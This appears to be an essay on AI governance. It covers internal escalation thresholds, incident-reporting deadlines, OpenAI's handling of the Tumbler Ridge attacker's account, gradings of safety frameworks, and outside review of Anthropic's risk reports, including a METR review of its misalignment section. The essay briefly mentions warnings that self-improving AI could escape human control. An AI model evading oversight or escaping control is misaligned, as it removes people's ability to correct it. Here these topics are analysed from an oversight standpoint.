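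These reports are good for discovering that a problem exists, but not for measuring how often it happens, because nobody knows how many pilots stay silent. An AI provider could copy most of the design by having an outsider receive near-miss reports, remove the names and pass on the rest. A firm of eighty people might use its auditor as the outsider. Competitors would find it harder to share near misses with each other, although the support firm's rivals may use the same licensed model and have the same problem with blood thinners.

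### How many reports are too many

Encouraging reports creates work. Suppose a larger provider receives 1,000 staff reports a year and spends two hours on each, for a total of 2,000 hours, or a little over one person-year. Ten of the reports reveal serious problems. A manager proposes that staff report only concerns they can document. This stricter threshold would halve the number of reports but miss three of the ten problems.

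| | All reports | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,000 | 500 |
| Hours | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Serious problems found | 10 | 7 |
| Hours per serious problem | 200 | 143 |

The choice between thresholds depends on whether the other 500 reports are worth investigating, even though the last row makes the stricter threshold look more efficient. Investigating those reports takes 1,000 hours and finds three problems, or about 333 hours per problem. At €60 an hour, each problem costs the provider about €20,000 to find.

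Whether that is too much depends on how severe the problems are. If each is a billing fault that would cost €5,000 before someone else noticed it, the provider would spend €60,000 to save €15,000, and the manager is right. If each would cut off 50 households, and the provider again prices a disconnection at €1,000, it would save €150,000 and should keep the lower threshold. If one of the three might kill someone, few directors would want to defend giving up the lower threshold to save half a person's salary. These calculations assume that the provider can prevent every problem it learns about. If it can prevent only half, each problem would have to cost €40,000, rather than €20,000, for the provider to break even.

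Nobody knows in advance how severe the problems would be that go unreported because escalation requires evidence, and the concerns that are hardest to document may be the least familiar ones. OpenAI's testers could say only that the GPT-4o update felt slightly off, so an evidence requirement would have excluded their concerns.

The provider can avoid most of this dilemma by accepting every report but investigating only some in full. A five-minute first look at all 1,000 takes 83 hours. Investigating 450 of them for the full two hours each brings the total to 983 hours, about the same as under the stricter threshold. This arrangement is better if the person doing the first look recognises at least eight of the ten serious problems. An experienced reader should find that easier than the reporters would. The provider can check for missed problems by fully investigating 20 randomly chosen rejected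 reports each year.

### Legal deadlines and protection for whistleblowers

Some concerns also have deadlines that the company doesn't set:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, after a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
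| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, after a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, after a safety incident | 72 hours |

The European deadlines are upper limits. Under Article 73, a provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. Signatories to the Code of Practice also send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

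These deadlines generally run from when the company becomes aware of the incident, so slow internal escalation leaves less time to report it. Suppose the benefits screener causes a serious incident in 2028. A caseworker tells the support firm's liaison on 1 March, and the liaison files the message under "complaints", where it stays until the monthly review on 14 March. If the firm became aware when the liaison read the message, it has two days left to report. A two-day internal deadline for deciding whether an incident is reportable would have left it almost two weeks.

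SB 53 also protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. A large developer must offer them an anonymous internal channel, update each reporter monthly, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. It must withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it. These protections don't cover most engineers and salespeople, who have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

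The RAISE Act has no whistleblower chapter, but New York's labour law already protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It requires companies with at least 50 workers, including the support firm, to have a confidential internal channel. The firm must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If it dismisses the reporter, it must prove that it had another reason. People can also go directly to an authority, and the European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous channel in November 2025. Signatories to the Code of Practice remind their staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year.

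### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attacker

All these deadlines concern incidents. In June 2025, OpenAI staff had to decide what to do about a user who might commit one.

Over several days that month, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI's automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to judge whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. Its vice president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), later told the Canadian government that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

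On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school, and finally herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 other people were injured. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed.

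OpenAI had already arranged to meet provincial officials on 11 February. The province told The Canadian Press (*No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026) that OpenAI did not mention its concerns about her at that meeting, but asked the next day for contact details for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

Accounts agree that about a dozen employees discussed a referral in 2025, but differ over who decided against it. The Decoder reports that management made the decision, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) suggests in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* that the employees did. Lawsuits by victims allege that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them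 (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

If the allegation is true, the warning reached people with the authority to act, and escalation failed because their other duties gave them a reason to avoid publicity. If the employees made the decision themselves, the fault lies more in the threshold for referral. A policy can guard against both failures. When a manager rejects an investigator's recommendation to refer a case, the manager should give a signed, written reason, and the investigator should be able to take the case to someone with no responsibility for the company's image. The company should also set a date to review the case, because banning a user closes one account but doesn't remove any danger they pose.

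OpenAI changed its threshold. O'Leary explained in the letter of 26 February that the company no longer expects a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. It also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described the resulting process. Trained staff review flagged accounts, send the most worrying for deeper investigation using structured criteria, and notify the police of an "imminent and credible" risk to others.

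The case for a high threshold is that most people who write about violence will never commit any. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers see 10,000 worrying accounts a year and five of the users will attack someone. Under a strict rule, the reviewers refer 100 accounts, including one attacker's. Under a more flexible rule, they refer 1,000, including three attackers', which adds 449 harmless people for each additional attacker. That is probably acceptable if the police only read a file and check whether the person owns a gun, but much less so if they send armed officers to each home. Even a correct referral may not prevent an attack, and nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the one in Tumbler Ridge.

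Any provider that lowers an escalation threshold should reopen its recent rejected cases, starting with the most severe. O'Leary wrote that the work with experts on the criteria had begun "several months ago". If OpenAI loosened the criteria before the attack, it could have applied them to accounts it had already banned and found this one in time. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, made a similar request in March, asking OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

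OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits that month and survivors filed 30 more in early September, according to The New York Times (2026). British Columbia sued on 21 September, seeking its recovery costs and a court order to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports. OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026), so outsiders may have to wait to learn how OpenAI made the decision.

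Canadian law has not yet changed. In June, the Government of Canada (2026) introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot services to assess and reduce risks, accept complaints and publish safety plans, under a new regulator. It would also introduce crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). But British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, objected that the bill does not require AI companies to report violent content to the police (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). The Government of British Columbia (2026) wants a national threshold for reporting credible threats. On 5 December the bill was still in committee, with amendments due in the new year (howardalaw, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). Unless Parliament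 adds a duty to report, each company will keep setting its own threshold for calling the police.

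## Whether written policies change what companies do

OpenAI already had a threshold for calling the police when its staff reviewed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025. OpenAI says the staff applied it. Eight months later, the attacker killed eight people. Staff can therefore follow a policy without preventing the harm it addresses.

It takes different evidence to show that a company has a rule, that its staff follow it and that it reduces harm. Anyone who reads the support firm's policy can find the rule that a person takes over a conversation about disconnection within two minutes. An auditor can check whether the agents follow it by timing fifty handovers. To learn whether the rule reduces harm, the firm would have to compare the number of households cut off before and after the rule took effect, and rule out other reasons for a change. Researchers have studied the content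 of AI companies' policies in much more depth than the effects of those policies.

### Gradings of published frameworks

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, more organisations are adopting policies, but not as fast as companies are deploying AI. Williams and Freund counted 11 companies that had adopted safety frameworks for their most capable models since Anthropic published the first in September 2023.

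The best-known grading is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies. The July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators. The institute gathered public documents, test results and companies' answers to a survey until 3 June, and seven experts then graded each company in six domains. The Future of Life Institute published these averages:

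| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F to D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F to C- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | F to D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F to D- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D- to D |

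Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic received a C+ overall and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The reviewers' comments are more useful than the letter grades. They found that frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. They advised OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. At xAI they found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release, so the company can breach one and still go ahead with a release.

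The grades are hard to check. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that seven people agreed or that some gave a B and others a D.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by Lily Stelling and colleagues, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to state their risk tolerance in numbers, to specify the capabilities at which they would pause, or to look systematically for unknown risks.

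Both gradings penalise missing numbers. That is fair where a company could measure the harm, but for a very rare catastrophe a company could raise its score by inventing a meaningless probability. The difficulty of estimating rare harms does not excuse companies' failure to look for unknown risks. A firm of eighty people can read a sample of conversations every month, and frontier developers have far more staff.

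### Whether companies keep to what they wrote

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the public behaviour of 16 companies against voluntary commitments they had made to the White House from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security but not disclosed it, because a detailed description would help thieves. These scores measure disclosure, so they are a poor guide to compliance when a company has good reasons for secrecy.

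Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, with an overall assessment of the risk from its models and its reasons for going ahead. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed in its August report a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous use. It therefore revised an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Classifiers are among the protections that Anthropic promises to maintain whatever its competitors do. An outsider who graded the policy during those months would have given the company credit for a safeguard that was partly missing.

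Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he was wrong to doubt the value of risk reports, because Anthropic disclosed alarming things it did not have to. This favourable view assumes that the company isn't leaving out the worst.

Outside reviewers can only partly test that assumption. METR (2026) examined the claim in Anthropic's February report that the company's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had supported the claim with a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

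The public version of the August report put the acceleration from AI below a factor of two, but omitted the private version's caveat that the true figure might be higher. Anthropic's duties under its policy begin at a factor of two, so readers would naturally take "less than two" as reassurance. METR, which had read both versions, thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed that threshold. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

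The reviews may also have affected what the company did. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November, and Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November. Anthropic attributed the decision to its own forecasts and was clearly close to making it before METR published, so the timing is only weak evidence that the review hastened it.

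### An analysis of 480 AI incidents

Few researchers have looked at what happens across many companies when AI systems fail. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz tried to do so in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026), using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They started with 1,365 records, kept those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the management of released systems, and excluded scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents.

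Software then searched the reports for signs that a company had met the requirements of the AI Act, NIST's framework and the EU's data protection law. Words such as "recall" and "shutdown" counted as evidence that the company had withdrawn the system. The software classed each incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence for each requirement.

The study found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires in 77.1% of incidents. Companies recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of cases, mostly after the harm had happened and under outside pressure. The data protection law applied to 219 incidents, but in 92.2% of these the record contained too little information to reach a verdict.

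These figures probably reflect press coverage as much as company practice. A journalist writing about a wrongful arrest has little reason to mention the software maker's monitoring plan. None of these companies was breaking Article 72, which will not apply to high-risk systems until December 2027.

Companies in the study detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Twenty-one of those (87.5%) counted as at least partially compliant with Article 72, compared with 24 (5.3%) of the 456 that outsiders found. Mumtaz and colleagues project from this that compliance could rise from below 10% to above 85% if companies monitored their systems.

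Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that this projection is not an experimental result. Nobody assigned companies to monitor or not to monitor, and a company that monitors may be better run in other ways. Faults that companies catch and fix quietly seldom reach the database, so the 24 are unlikely to be typical. The analysis is also circular in a way that Mumtaz and colleagues do not discuss. Their software used how an incident came to light as part of its evidence of monitoring, so incidents that companies found themselves were bound to score well.

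Even a perfect version of this study couldn't show that monitoring prevents harm, because it includes only failures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 companies with monitoring have a public incident, compared with 100 of 1,000 companies without it. The companies with monitoring have 80% fewer incidents, but a researcher who saw only the 120 incidents couldn't work this out without knowing how many companies of each type had no incident.

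### Plans to prevent pollution

Better evidence comes from environmental law. By the 1990s, 14 American states had passed laws that required manufacturing plants to study how they used toxic chemicals and write a plan for using or releasing less. The laws generally let each plant choose its own goals and methods, much as California's SB 53 lets a frontier developer write its own safety framework.

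Lori Bennear, in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), compared plants subject to state planning laws with plants elsewhere, using data on about 31,000 plants over time. Because states adopted the laws in different years, Bennear could separate their effect from the general decline in pollution. The laws were associated with a fall of roughly 30% in toxic releases, but after about six years Bennear could no longer detect an effect.

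Plants may have made the cheap improvements first and then run out of them, or managers may have started copying the previous year's plan. If the second explanation is right, an AI policy could become stale in much less than six years, because the systems it covers change every few months.

The size of the effect is uncertain because plants reported their own releases and did not have to report chemicals they used in small amounts. In a later study of Massachusetts, Bennear estimated that as much as 40% of the reported decline might have come from plants falling below the reporting threshold.

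Responsible Care, a voluntary scheme in the same industry, did worse. American chemical companies founded it after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, and in its early years it had no outside audits or real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable non-members. Some companies may have joined for the sake of their reputation.

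These studies suggest that a legal duty to plan can change behaviour even when the law doesn't dictate the plan's contents, and that a promise without consequences may not. The findings may not fully apply to AI, because a plant that wastes fewer chemicals often saves money, while a developer that delays a model usually loses it.

### Whether a self-written policy can bind its author

Sceptics argue that a company's own policy restrains it only for as long as the company wishes. The argument has four premises:

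1. The company can change the policy without anyone else's consent.
2. It will want to change the policy when following it costs more than changing it.
3. A safety limit costs most when it matters most, because a dangerously capable model is also a valuable one.
4. Outsiders can't make the change costly enough to outweigh this.

If all four are true, the limit holds only when the company would have behaved the same way without it.

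Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitment to pause fits the argument well. The company reasoned that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace, and that the burden of crossing a threshold had given it an incentive not to declare one crossed. No outsider had to accept these reasons before the change took effect. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

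The fourth premise is the most open to doubt, because a company that breaks a promise can lose staff, customers and its reputation. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a public statement accusing Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first". The organisers also cite the dropped commitment to pause. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists Nobel and Turing prize winners among the signatories, along with Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face and Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster technological development. Jezos presumably doesn't want Anthropic to restore that commitment, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of support for restoring it.

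The statement was published on 18 November and had more than 1,000 signatures by the 24th. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched the largest sale of shares in history on the 19th, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Nobody knows how much it would have raised without the criticism, but any financial cost of the broken promise was not large enough to stop the sale.

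Williams and Freund defend the change, although they disliked it at first. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, but it believed it would then lose its influence on safety. It could keep the promise and use the exception for careless competitors, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last option because they think a company should be honest about what it will do.

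This is a good argument against making a promise that a company already expects to break. A false promise also misleads governments, which may delay a law because they think companies are already managing the problem. But Williams and Freund acknowledge that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, adds that anyone who builds superintelligence because others would do it less safely takes on an even greater responsibility to change those circumstances. By that standard, a company must do more than be honest about the race.

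A company can also keep its commitments open to revision but restrict how it revises them. For example, it could announce each change 90 days in advance and apply the old rules to any model already in training. Under these rules, Anthropic could still have corrected a promise it no longer believed in, but no developer could loosen a limit for a model about to cross it. The support firm can do the same by barring its directors from raising a risk limit between a test and the release decision.

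Eadicicco reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of advanced models. This doesn't refute the sceptics, who would point out that Anthropic decides when the pause starts and ends.

### Reviews, certificates, audits and penalties

A remedy has to give someone outside the company a say in the policy, or make breaking it more expensive.

| Remedy | What outsiders can learn | If the company fails | Main weakness |
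|---|---|---|---|
| External review of risk reports | Whether the evidence supports the conclusions | Public criticism | The company controls the evidence |
| Certification | Whether the required processes exist and run | It loses the certificate | A well-run process can produce an unsafe system |
| Compliance audit | Whether staff followed the policy | The board or the public finds out | A company can follow a weak policy perfectly |
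| Evaluators inside the company | How staff make decisions before a release | Public criticism | The company can end the access |
| Legal penalties | Whatever the law lets a regulator demand | A fine or a court order | The duty has to be specific, and the fine large |

External review has already found errors, but its terms can affect its value. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a reviewer who knows about a veto may write more cautiously.

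METR had the right to reveal that its November assessment of acceleration had been redacted and whether the redactions affected its findings. It used that right to point out how much of its evidence was missing. METR had received internal data and interviews from August to October, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both points are reasonable. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the evidence, which might let lawmakers check the work without giving the details to competitors.

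In October, Anthropic went further and began giving METR staff access similar to an employee's, as announced in its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six of them work in Anthropic's offices with its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still require some redactions. The consultancy Accenture will also supply evaluators, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Such evaluators can watch a model during training and talk to the people building it, so they could notice a missing classifier long before the next risk report.

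Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks embedded evaluators can't be a real check. METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and all its authority depends on Anthropic's permission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison fails on the most important point, because a bank can't remove its supervisor. Gyges' objections apply to evaluators as a substitute for regulation, but they are much weaker against evaluators as an addition to a policy that nobody outside the company would otherwise check.

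Another difficulty is that Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture, although it says evaluators should not depend on it financially. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), the company itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this view. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator on a trial with 473 plants. For a random half, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Under the usual system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when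 it was above it, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The trial is the best evidence here that the design of an audit can reduce harm, but it changed several things together, so it can't show how much the payment mattered by itself.

A certificate has the same problem if the company chooses and pays the certifier. It also covers less than customers may assume, because ISO/IEC 42001 specifies processes but not a level of safety. A compliance audit, such as Anthropic's yearly outside review, can show whether people use those processes.

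Legal penalties could directly make it more expensive to break a promise, but current penalties are small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised in November. The law also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so the fines may not cover promises it makes only in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

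Most governments are not yet equipped to check compliance. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed the readiness of 24 countries from public information. Most had set up institutions, but verification and accountability were weaker, and fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

The support firm doesn't have to wait for any of this, because its customer, the energy supplier, can hold it to the two-minute rule. The firm could write the rule into their contract, and then it could not drop the rule without the supplier's consent. It could also share its handover times each month and pay €50 for each late handover. If a tenth of the 400 monthly conversations about disconnection were handed over late, the firm would pay €2,000 a month.
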